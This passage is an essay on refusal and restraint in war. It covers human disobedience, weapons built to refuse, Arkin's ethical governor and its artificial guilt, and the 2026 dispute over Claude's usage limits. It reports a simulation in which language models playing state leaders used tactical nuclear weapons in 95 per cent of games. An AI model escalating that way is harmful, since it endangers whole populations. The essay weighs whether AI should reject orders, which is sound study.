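Bernard Wolfe's novel *Limbo* (1952) has two such computers, both called EMSIAC, which run the opposing sides of a third world war and send orders by ticker tape. They treat the war as a game of chess, and when one is disabled, the other stops because it has no opponent. The survivors blame the computers for the war, but Ryder (2020) argues in *EMSIAC Wars* that Wolfe blames the people who built them and followed their orders.

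The hero, an army surgeon called Martine, deserts on the day when, as he writes, "my unrobotized side, said no". He steals a plane, and when the computer EMSIAC prints an order for him to stop, he smashes the printer. The computer's authority over him had consisted only of printed orders. Martine later decides that everyone he knew had been a "little EMSIAC", and that the big one had only put all their little wars together.

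Eighteen years later, Martine finds that his old colleague Helder has taken a joke in Martine's war diary seriously and founded a peace movement whose members have their arms and legs cut off. Many of them then fit mechanical limbs, which are stronger than natural ones and make better weapons. A new war begins. Helder had been stockpiling weapons while preaching peace, and he did so without instructions from a computer.

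Ryder thinks armies now use people as alibis for machines, which reverses the situation in the novel. Computers do most of the work of flying a drone and finding its targets, while a human operator approves the strike and takes the blame if it goes wrong. The operator's superiors expect results, so the operator has little reason to refuse. Ryder also doubts that any decision is distinctively human, because a soldier who balks at shooting is one whose training has failed.

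That goes too far. Many armies teach soldiers that they must disobey a plainly criminal order, so a soldier who refuses one may be doing what the training required. But Ryder's doubt about the operator is serious, because a person who could refuse in principle but never does provides no restraint.

### How often people refuse

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the killing from the air and landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers hiding in a bunker. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they fired on the villagers, and got other pilots to fly the villagers to safety. He then reported the killing, and a commander ordered the troops to stop.

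Nobody had ordered Thompson to shoot anyone. A few infantrymen on the ground did refuse direct orders to fire, but the others carried on without them. Thompson made a difference because he had a helicopter, guns and a radio, and was willing to threaten his own side. A robot that only declined to fire would have been more like those infantrymen than like Thompson.

The other famous case is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. The computers reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

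Petrov refused to believe a computer, though people often describe him as the man who refused to start a nuclear war. His job was to report, and the decision to launch belonged to others, who might have had doubts of their own. His case supports Wiener's wish for a person who can check the machine more than it supports the argument about disobedience. An engineer could program a computer to treat very small attacks as probable false alarms. Petrov's advantage was that he could use knowledge of war that nobody had put into the system.

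Both men are famous partly because they were unusual. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his nearly 500 men that they were about to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in Poland, and that older men who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did, according to the historian Christopher Browning in *Ordinary Men* (1992). More dropped out once the shooting started, but Browning estimated that at least 80 per cent of the men called on to shoot continued until they had killed about 1,500 people.

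The American psychologist Stanley Milgram found similar obedience among civilians in the early 1960s. He told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake, and 26 out of 40 went all the way to the highest voltage. In another version, two of the experimenter's assistants posed as fellow volunteers and refused to go on, and only 4 out of 40 volunteers continued to the end. Unlike these volunteers, a soldier who disobeys may go to prison. Soldiers are also loyal to each other. Ryder cites a US Army survey in which 45 per cent of soldiers would not have reported a comrade they saw injuring or killing a civilian.

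This evidence weakens the case for relying on individual conscience to prevent massacres, because a commander who wants civilians shot can usually find enough people to do it. It damages the political argument less, because a ruler has to worry about refusal spreading, and Milgram's two rebels show how quickly it can. Governments sometimes contain it. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese government imprisoned him and sent the army in under other officers. In Petrograd, the mutiny spread from one regiment to most of the garrison within a day.

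### Building a machine that refuses

Engineers can build a weapon that sometimes will not fire, either by fitting a lock that needs a code or by writing software rules that block certain attacks. Whether this counts as refusal depends on why refusal matters. If refusal has to come from conscience, a locked weapon does not refuse. In the political argument, refusal matters because it protects a crowd from its ruler. A locked gun leaves the crowd just as safe as a soldier who is ashamed to shoot, provided the ruler cannot remove the lock.

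Suppose that each soldier in a unit of 100 has a 5 per cent chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, and that each decides independently. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so at least one soldier will almost certainly refuse. Those who refuse may persuade others or talk to a newspaper, though about 95 soldiers will probably obey.

If 100 robots run the same software, and it has a 5 per cent chance of blocking the order, then there is a 5 per cent chance that no robot fires and otherwise they all do. A robot army might therefore stop a massacre completely where a human army would have had only a few dissenters. But a ruler can test the software beforehand and replace it if the robots fail to fire, which nobody can do with the private opinions of 100 soldiers.

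So somebody has to control the rules, and each candidate poses a problem. If the army controls them, they protect people against a rogue operator or a stolen weapon, but not against a government that has decided to commit the crime. If the manufacturer controls them, a company can veto the decisions of an elected government. A court or an international body might control them, but few governments would go into battle with weapons that outsiders could switch off. Whoever controls the rules, enemy soldiers who learn what makes a weapon hold its fire can use that knowledge to protect themselves, as soldiers already do when they hide in hospitals.

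A learning machine might refuse orders that nobody had listed in advance, which would be closer to what a soldier does. Commanders have to accept that they cannot be sure which orders a soldier will reject, but the same uncertainty about a machine would alarm everyone in the chain of command.

### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 the US government and the AI company Anthropic fell out over who should set such limits. The Defense Department had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million the previous summer, and the company's terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department, by then calling itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

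On 26 February the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But he said it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions, and he gave Anthropic until the next afternoon to agree.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement later that day. He allowed that autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but objected that current models were too unreliable. Without proper oversight, he said, such weapons could not be trusted to exercise the judgement that professional troops show every day.

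The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law.

The dispute so far was over a contract, and it was the company that refused. But Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, also objected to the model itself. He told CNBC in March that Anthropic's policy preferences were baked into Claude through its constitution and its "soul", and that they could pollute the supply chain and leave troops with ineffective equipment. The constitution, a document published that January, sets out the values Anthropic tries to train into Claude. People at the company had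 informally called an earlier version the "soul" document. "Soul" here refers to trained character and values and has no religious meaning.

Michael had reason to think the document is meant to affect which orders the model will follow. One passage compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even Anthropic. Its reason is essentially Arendt's, though it does not cite her. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and AI could remove that need.

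The government's strongest point is about legitimacy, since voters can remove a president but not the people who write a company's constitution. Software that might reject a lawful order is also a real military problem. But a government that insists on equipment limited only by the law is asking to be trusted with the law, which it can change or interpret for itself. Soldiers are also supposed to obey lawful orders, but each of them has to decide whether an order is plainly criminal, and no supplier can settle that for all of them in advance.

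The dispute also showed how weak a supplier's refusal can be. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic's rival OpenAI said it had reached an agreement with the department, with limits it described as similar. In 2025, Anthropic itself had announced versions of Claude for national security customers and advertised that they refused less often when handling classified material. Even if training reliably instils the intended values, the company can revise them in the next version, and a customer who dislikes them can buy another model.

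## The case for robots without fear or hatred

Although soldiers sometimes refuse orders to kill civilians, they also kill civilians without orders, sometimes because they want revenge for a dead friend or are so frightened that they shoot before they know who is there. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that a robot need not have fear or anger and might therefore obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Those laws forbid attacks on civilians and on enemies who are wounded or have surrendered. They also limit the harm that attacks on lawful targets may do to nearby civilians.

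Arkin thinks a machine's lack of fear and heart could protect people, though that lack was part of what made Miessner's dog of war a frightening idea. In 2006 he proposed a project on the subject to the US Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. He planned to survey opinion in the first year, design a system in the second, and build and test a prototype in the third.

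### What a robot could do better

Arkin's best argument for military robots concerns self-preservation more than hatred. A soldier who cannot tell whether a man is reaching for a gun or a telephone may die if he waits to find out. A robot can wait, because its owners lose only a machine if the man turns out to be armed. Even Fleischman, in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, accepts that a robot searching a house could hold its fire until somebody shot at it, and that it would not go on a rampage after losing a comrade.

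Arkin adds that robots could have sensors that see through walls, and could combine reports from many places faster than a person can. Robots that worked alongside soldiers could also record what they did, and he hopes the robots' presence alone would prevent some crimes.

Arkin also says that robots need not share the human tendency, under stress, to fit new information to an existing belief. His example is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Fleischman blames the ship's software, which had reused a tracking label that had just belonged to a friendly fighter coming in to land. As a result, the climbing airliner seemed to be descending like an attacker. He writes that most of the crew had correct data, but nobody aboard was willing to question the computer. A calm machine would have received the same wrong label,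 so the case supports Arkin only if the machine would have detected that the aircraft was climbing.

Arkin argues that robots could kill fewer civilians unlawfully than soldiers do, not that they would be perfect. If soldiers would unlawfully kill ten civilians in an operation and robots would kill six, sending the robots would save four lives. Pointing out that robots will sometimes kill the wrong people therefore doesn't refute his argument.

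### What troops in Iraq told the Army

Arkin therefore needed evidence about how soldiers behave. His main source was the Office of the Surgeon General (Army)'s *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). As Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, explains, the Army team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. Earlier surveys in the series had not covered ethics. This one included statements such as "I would report a unit member for the mistreatment of a non-combatant", and questions about what the troops had done themselves. Arkin took these results from the report:

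| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

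Well over a third of the troops would have allowed torture to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents. Seventeen per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. About 10 per cent admitted to unnecessarily hitting or kicking a non-combatant or damaging Iraqi property. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels.

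In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an Army official defended the troops, saying that anger was a normal reaction to seeing friends killed and that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. Her second claim may be true of many who approved of torture, but it cannot be true of the tenth who admitted mistreating people or property.

Published figures differ on how many soldiers would have reported a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 581 of the 1,320 soldiers, or 44 per cent, while Arkin's figure implies 55 per cent. By either figure, a large share would not have done so. The paper also gives higher rates of misconduct than Arkin does, with 13 per cent of soldiers admitting needless damage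 to property and 6 per cent admitting that they had hit or kicked someone.

These results are good evidence that ordinary troops break the rules, and people probably understate their own offences. They are weaker evidence about massacres, since the troops were admitting to hitting people and damaging property. Anger also leaves much of the misconduct unexplained. Suppose that half the troops were very angry and mistreated people at twice the rate of the others. If the overall rate was 10 per cent, the rates in the two halves would be about 13.3 and 6.7 per cent. Even if anger caused the whole difference, removing it would lower the overall rate only to 6.7 per cent, leaving two-thirds of the mistreatment.

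Some of the other causes of war crimes that Arkin lists would affect robots too, such as unclear orders, an enemy who is hard to identify and pressure from above for a high body count. The German policemen at Józefów killed because their commander had orders to have the Jews there shot, and a robot without hatred could have carried out the same orders.

### Training as the alternative

Arkin considers it unrealistic to expect normal people to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even with training. Warner and colleagues' study suggests that a short course might help a good deal. In the winter of 2007–08, the leaders of an American brigade in Iraq spent 60 to 90 minutes with small groups of their soldiers, discussing clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Before the course, 13.6 per cent of a sample of soldiers (54 of 397) admitted damaging property needlessly.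 About three months after it, 5.0 per cent (21 of 421) did. The share who would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent.

The brigade had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may not explain all of the improvement. Warner and colleagues found that the amount and intensity of combat predicted misconduct better than anything else, and combat in Iraq was easing at the time. In *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), the Army's survey of the following year, soldiers interviewed that autumn said things had become calmer. Soldiers who had just taken an ethics course may also have been less willing to admit misconduct.

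ICRC's *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (2024) offers some support from a different kind of study, a survey of 1,126 trainee US Army officers. They faced hypothetical choices between military advantage, the safety of their own soldiers and the safety of civilians, and those with more training in the laws of war gave more weight to civilians. Answering a survey is much easier than making a decision under fire, but the two studies together suggest that Arkin should compare his robots with well-trained soldiers.

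### How the ethical governor works

*Governing Lethal Behavior* (Arkin and Briggs, 2010) lists four special parts of Arkin's design. Ethical behaviour control builds rules into how the robot generates its actions. The ethical governor checks each lethal action before the robot carries it out. The ethical adapter changes the robot's behaviour after something has gone wrong, and the responsibility advisor tells human operators what they are taking responsibility for.

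*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presents a prototype of the governor. It is named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. Watt's device continually adjusted the engine's speed, whereas this one works more like a gate that allows or blocks an attack. Because people write its rules, McCulloch would have called the robot "moral" rather than "ethical".

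The process begins when the robot's ordinary control software proposes an attack. The robot's sensors have already classified the target, for example as a combatant or non-combatant, with a measure of certainty. People set the minimum certainty required before the mission begins. The governor turns the sensor data and the mission plan into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".

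It then compares these statements with two sets of coded rules, prohibitions that forbid an attack and obligations that require one. One prohibition, for example, applies whenever the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. The laws of war are in long-term memory, and changing them takes permission from two people. The orders for the mission are in short-term memory.

The test can be written as a single condition:

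fire only if (the target is identified) AND (no prohibition applies) AND (at least one obligation applies) AND (the expected collateral damage is within the limit)

Most soldiers may shoot an enemy whenever the law and their orders permit it, but the robot may shoot only if its orders also require it to.

The governor estimates collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property, by taking the weapon most likely to destroy the target and testing different points at which to release it. It rejects any point that would break a prohibition and looks for the one that would do the least harm. The harm allowed depends on the target's military importance, which people rate from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a rating of 1 allows no collateral damage, 2 allows a low amount, 3 and 4 allow a medium amount, and 5 allows a high amount. If the harm would exceed the limit, the governor tries a less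 powerful weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack and reports which rule was responsible, so that the robot or its commander can make another plan.

Arkin and colleagues stress that these limits are hypothetical, but any such system needs some limits. A commander who rated every target 5 would remove the last part of the test without changing any law in the robot's memory.

### A convoy beside a hospital

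Arkin and colleagues tested the governor on a simulated drone whose control software would attack every enemy it identified. In one trial, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because it classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark.

Another trial involved a small enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and an occupied taxi to the south. The drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, with these invented properties:

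| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of damage to buildings | Radius of harm to non-combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellfire | 20% | 10 feet | 20 feet |
| GBU-12 | 90% | 500 feet | 2,000 feet |

The drone identified the convoy inside a permitted zone. No rule prohibited an attack, and the rule "Enemy convoys must be engaged" required one. The governor selected the bomb because it was the more effective weapon, then tried release points until it found one that would damage neither the hospital nor the flats. The bomb might still kill the people in the taxi, but the mission's rating allowed limited collateral damage, so the governor permitted the attack.

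The two radii show how much depends on the estimate of harm. A hospital 600 feet from the explosion would be outside the circle for damage to buildings but well inside the circle for harm to people. The governor's decision would then depend on its count of patients and its estimate of how much the walls would protect them.

The order in which the governor tries weapons also matters. It stopped once the bomb had passed its checks, so it never tried the missiles, which might have spared the taxi. If each missile has an independent 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, four have about a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59), compared with 90 per cent for one bomb. The laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, so a lawyer might well ask whether 59 per cent was good enough. The programmers had settled that question when they set the governor to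 try the most effective weapon first.

The trials showed that the governor can apply coded rules to facts it already has. They did not test whether a drone can get those facts right, and they did not compare the governor with soldiers. Human officers had already made the same decision about a funeral in 2006, when American forces in Afghanistan watched a large group of suspected Taliban at a cemetery through a drone's camera and held their fire.

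### Artificial guilt

The governor does not respond when an attack turns out worse than it predicted. Arkin's 2007 proposal therefore included "affective functions" to change the robot's behaviour after it acted unethically, according to an abstract reproduced in FoAM's *robot ethics*. In 2009, he and Patrick Ulam worked out one of these functions, which they called guilt.

The robot's guilt is a number that starts at zero. After an attack, the ethical adapter compares the actual collateral damage with the governor's estimate. If the damage was greater, the number goes up, and it cannot come down during the mission. Each time the number passes a threshold, the adapter switches off another group of weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, the robot can no longer use lethal force.

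Suppose each unexpected civilian death adds 15 points, the robot's bombs switch off at 30 points, and all its weapons switch off at 100. The robot expects its first attack to kill one civilian, but the attack kills four. The three unexpected deaths add 45 points, so the robot loses its bombs. If a later attack kills four more civilians than expected, the total reaches 105 and the robot stops firing.

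The mechanism is a counter that restricts weapons. A person who feels guilty believes that he has done wrong, suffers because of it and often wants to make amends. The counter requires none of this. It also measures unexpected harm more than wrongdoing. If the governor predicts five civilian deaths and five occur, the number does not change, though a soldier who had fired the shot might think about those five people for the rest of his life.

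In the terms of the 1943 paper, the mechanism resembles negative feedback, with excess damage as the error instead of the angle between a torpedo and its target. But it doesn't correct the source of the error. If the governor underestimates how far a bomb throws fragments, taking the bombs away prevents another bad strike that day but leaves the faulty estimate in place. A soldier who felt guilty might go back and ask what went wrong.

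The counter could still be useful to people near the next target. Soldiers can explain their guilt away or feel it only years later, whereas the robot cannot make excuses and loses its weapons at once.

### Telling fighters from civilians

The most serious technical objection concerns the test's first condition, "The target is identified." This may be the hardest condition to establish in a war where fighters wear ordinary clothes. Arkin lists the need for better ways to distinguish combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve.

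High accuracy may not be enough. If a robot watches 1,000 people, 20 of whom are fighters, and its software classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly, it will identify 19 of the fighters. It will also label 49 of the 980 civilians as fighters, so 72 per cent of the people it labels as fighters will be civilians.

Arkin can reply that the robot doesn't have to shoot. His design lets it move closer or gather more information when its certainty is too low, and a robot that waits for someone to open fire will make far fewer mistakes. This is a good answer for a robot searching a house but a less helpful one for a drone that attacks from a distance. Commanders may also dislike a weapon that always lets the enemy shoot first.

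Better cameras solve only part of the problem, because a civilian's legal protection can depend on what he is doing. A farmer may lawfully be attacked while he is burying a bomb beside a road, but from the air he may look like a farmer burying a water pipe, who may not be attacked. Fleischman cites an argument that a formal system of moral reasoning would need a complete description of everything relevant to a situation, a "God's eye view", and concludes that combat is too changeable for an ethical governor to be possible. His conclusion is too strong, because soldiers don't have a complete description either, and Arkin needs only to show that a robot would make fewer mistakes than they do.

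### Where coded rules run out

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a moral choice that a computer provably cannot always get right. A known villain has written the software for a railway switch and says she has reformed. A robot may read the whole program, and must detain her if some input would send a train into a group of workers and let her go otherwise. One choice is clearly right and no information is hidden, but no algorithm can identify the right choice for every possible program.

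The proof builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. Suppose a program A could always determine whether any other program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program B that takes the text of a program, uses A to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. B runs forever if A outputs yes and stops if A outputs no. When B is given its own text, A's output is therefore wrong either way, so no such program A can exist. Englert and colleagues show that checking whether a dangerous instruction will ever run is impossible in the same general sense.

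The proof is a limited problem for Arkin's robot because it rules out only a method that works for every possible program. Engineers can still check particular programs, especially simple ones. Arkin told Robohub that the logic in his system does not have to be deep because the rules are so explicit. A governor that used 20 yes-or-no statements would have about a million combinations to handle (2²⁰), and a computer could check its answer to each one. Engineers can also program a weapon to hold its fire when the governor produces no answer. Englert and colleagues do not claim that a human guard would do better with the villain's program.

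A more practical difficulty is that some laws of war are not yes-or-no rules. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, but no treaty specifies how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, argues more broadly that people have no consistent moral theory to program. Under some theories, a rescue robot should save the larger group, while under others it must give everyone an equal chance. Arkin can avoid much of this problem because governments have already agreed on the laws of war, but the prototype's table of proportionality limits still consists of moral judgements.

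### Losing mercy along with rage

Replacing soldiers with robots would remove sympathy from the battlefield along with fear and anger. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, once saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he said he also held his fire because a man holding up his trousers was plainly a fellow creature. The shot would have been lawful, so the governor's laws of war would not have blocked it.

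Arkin's own article contains evidence that such restraint may be common. He cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only about 15 per cent of American infantrymen interviewed during the Second World War had fired at the enemy in battle, and a study in which half the F-86 pilots in Korea never fired their guns. Arkin uses these figures to show how hard it is to make people fight. Historians have since questioned Marshall's research, and men may hold their fire from fear as well as pity. But if some of these men held their fire because they were reluctant to kill, an army of robots would kill enemies whom soldiers would have spared.

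In a related argument about drones, Carnegie Council's *The New Assassination Bureau* (2012) says that the restraints on war depend on human beings fighting it. It concedes that these restraints are flimsy and that armies constantly override them. Soldiers' pity is also selective. They may pity a frightened boy who resembles a younger brother but not a villager whose language they cannot understand.

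A defender of Arkin could argue that some acts of mercy can be written as rules. Programmers could tell the robot to spare any enemy who is unarmed or running away, and because the robot doesn't need to protect itself, it could follow this rule more consistently than soldiers do. The rule would have saved the man with the trousers. But it would not help in cases nobody had foreseen, and a commander who was losing a war would have a reason to switch it off. It also would not satisfy people who think that whoever kills must act for moral reasons.

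### What engineers have built and tested since

In 2014 Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory tested a small robot that predicted the results of its possible actions before choosing one. Its task was to stop other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. It reliably saved a single robot. When two were heading for the hole, it sometimes saved one, but in 14 of 33 trials it wavered for so long that both fell in. The robot had no feelings to impair its judgement, but it still failed because its rule gave it no good way to choose between two people.

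In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called ASIMOV to develop tests that measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to deal with it. The programme does not build weapons. Its tests address the gap in Arkin's trials, since showing that robots behave better than soldiers requires a fair way to compare them.

The weapons themselves have developed faster. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits that keep a drone on a moving target after jamming has cut its radio link. A pilot chooses the target, and the kit guides the drone to it. The kits are far more advanced than the Mk 24 torpedo, but the problem they solve is closer to the torpedo's than to the ethical governor's.

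In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the leaders of rival states. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models were making strategic decisions with no coded laws of war to stop them, so the games did not test Arkin's design. No people played, so the results do not show that human leaders would have been more careful. But fear of nuclear war is one reason leaders have held back from using nuclear weapons since 1945, while Arkin treats fear mainly as a cause of crimes.

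## The argument that killing in war requires a moral agent

Even if Arkin turns out to be right and robots kill fewer civilians than well-trained soldiers do, many people would still object to letting a robot choose whom to kill. A speaker quoted in *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) gave three causes of the horror people feel at these weapons: machines with their own ideas about whom to harm, decisions in which people have no role, and machines that have too little information to be accurate. Engineers may eventually fix the inaccuracy, but several philosophers have tried to explain what would still be wrong if they did.

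Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, looked for objections to autonomous weapons that no improvement in technology could remove and that would not count equally against driverless cars, and they offered two.

### Whether moral judgement can be written as rules

Their first argument is that no machine can exercise moral judgement, because a machine could do so only if somebody could write moral judgement down as a complete set of rules, and nobody can. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a blog post on the paper, explains that this matters in war because the just war tradition expects those who fight to be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them.

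For the second premise, Purves and colleagues rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically "would strike one as wrong". For example, the rule that a soldier must not shoot a man who has dropped his rifle needs an exception for a man who drops it to throw a grenade, and then some way of telling a grenade from a water bottle that he is offering to a wounded friend. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. Even philosophers who believe in principles, such as John Stuart Mill, usually accept that people need judgement to apply them.

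The first premise is much weaker, because programmers do not have to write out the rules a machine will follow. McCulloch's imaginary chess player learned the rules from its opponents' reactions, and the blog post makes the same objection using modern machine learning as its example. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) proposes that a machine learn good conduct by imitating people of good character. The idea comes from Aristotle, whom McDowell had cited against moral codes. Aristotle thought that the young lack practical wisdom because it comes from experience of particular cases. Berberich and Diepold infer that a machine could not have it either until it had learned from realistic data.

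McDowell's point counts against Arkin's governor, which applies coded rules, but hardly at all against a machine trained on cases. Purves and colleagues wrote that if they were right, their claims would hold for future artificial intelligence "into perpetuity", but engineers now build the most capable systems by training them on examples, and the argument already looks dated. A trained network still runs on step-by-step instructions, as a defender could point out, but those instructions describe how to adjust and multiply numbers, and nobody has to codify morality to write them. A machine may also learn the wrong lesson from its examples, but that is the sort of technical problem that Purves and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on.

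One compromise is to let the machine handle clear cases and refer hard ones to a person. Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, objects that a weapon that has to wait for a person's decision loses its speed and its ability to work without a radio link, which are two of the main military reasons for having it. He also argues that recognising a hard moral question takes as much ethical ability as answering it. That seems too strong, since a medical student can often tell that a case is beyond her, but the worry remains for hard cases that look easy.

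### Doing the right thing for no reason

In the second argument, Purves and colleagues grant that the machine may do everything right. They distinguish mistakes about the facts, such as taking a camera for a gun, from mistakes in carrying out a decision, such as firing a moment too late, and accept that machines may make far fewer of both. Moral mistakes are different, since someone can know all the facts and still weigh them wrongly. They think a machine will always fall short morally because it cannot act for reasons. On one common account, to act for a reason is to want something and believe that the act will bring it about. On another, it is to treat some fact as counting in favour of the act. They think a computer does neither. If a robot spares a wounded man, on their view, his wound has changed what the robot does, but the robot has not treated it as a reason to spare him.

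Purves and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a soldier who is unmoved by the harm he does. He takes no pleasure in killing, and he follows the laws of war and his orders as well as anyone, but the fact that a shot will kill somebody never strikes him as a reason not to fire. Most people would rather an army send an equally effective soldier with ordinary moral feelings than send this man. Purves and colleagues think we should feel the same about sending robots. Some sociopaths get into armies because recruiters fail to spot them, but that is very different from a national policy of sending large numbers of them to war.

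The example is powerful, though perhaps for the wrong reason. People who meet such a man in real life have good grounds to fear what he will do when nobody is checking, and they may still fear him after being told that he always obeys the rules. Someone who truly believed that he does might feel much less strongly about him.

Purves and colleagues also describe a racist soldier who fights in a just war and shoots only legitimate targets, but does so because he hates their ethnic group. The example shows that motives matter to people even when the results are the same, but it also helps opponents of their argument. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom wrote the 2015 paper, admit that the objection "cuts both ways", since a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. *Should autonomous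 weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) concludes that a weapon incapable of bad motives is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for good reasons but may not, and that only ideal troops would be better. James Simpson also calls the 2015 argument unsound in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024).

Whether the robot is morally better than the soldier in this comparison depends on how bad killing from hatred is compared with killing for no reason. If 80 of 100 soldiers fire for decent reasons and 20 from hatred, those 20 must be weighed against 100 robots with no motives, and none of these philosophers offers a way to do that.

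Purves and colleagues claimed that there is a strong reason against using these weapons, but that other reasons could outweigh it. In the blog post's example, a soldier chooses the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine does so 5 per cent of the time, so using the soldier for 100 attacks means 15 more wrong targets. Purves and colleagues can accept using the machine in that case and still say that something is lost. But then their argument changes the decision only where machines are about as good as soldiers or slightly better, and Arkin hopes they will be much better.

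Artillery shells do not act for reasons either, and few people think that makes them worse than bayonets. Purves and colleagues can answer that a shell does not choose anyone. Landmines are a harder case for them. In a note, they consider a mine that could tell soldiers from civilians. They accept that their objection applies to this mine and not to an ordinary one, since only this mine would choose whom to kill, but they add that its ability to spare civilians would make it morally better in that respect. Their position is consistent, but civilians who had to walk through a minefield would find it strange that the mine that spares them has a moral defect the ordinary one lacks.

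### Whose reasons count

Perhaps the reasons that matter are those of whoever sends the weapon. MacIntosh (2017) argues that deploying a robot is ethically much like deploying a soldier, because both mean delegating a task to something the commander does not directly control. There are long-established legal and moral rules for such delegation. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends even weapons that select and attack targets without supervision, arguing that they can extend a person's will rather than replace it.

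Suppose an officer sends an underwater weapon into an enemy naval base with instructions to sink warships because they are blockading her country's ports. That reason applies to every ship the weapon is likely to hit. Now suppose she sends a drone over a town with instructions to kill fighters, and it kills a man who was digging a drain. She had a reason to kill fighters, but no one had judged that this man was one. Her reasons seem to cover the first case well and the second badly, although the machine might be equally sophisticated in both.

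The time between launch and strike also matters. In a draft on the rule of law, MacIntosh discusses the worry that the moment before a weapon strikes is the last chance to reconsider. Nobody can call back a shell, but it is in the air for only a minute or so, while a drone may search for hours, during which the two sides may agree to a ceasefire.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) finds a problem at an earlier stage, before anyone proposes a strike, when language-model agents can combine data and analyse intelligence. If the agents decide what to look into and what it means, a machine has supplied the officer's reasons for approving the strike. The paper concludes that armies cannot use agents for this work and also keep the human judgement that everyone says they want. Dependence alone can't be the problem, since officers have always depended on analysts, but an officer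 can cross-examine an analyst. The conclusion is therefore most convincing where the officer has no time or means to check the agents' work in the same way.

*Lethal autonomous weapons and the rise of violence without moral restraints* (2026) examines whether soldiers who work with autonomous weapons suffer from "moral deskilling", a decline in judgement that comes from leaving decisions to machines. If they do, an army cannot assume that the person who launches the weapon will keep supplying the moral judgement the weapon lacks.

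### Dignity and respect

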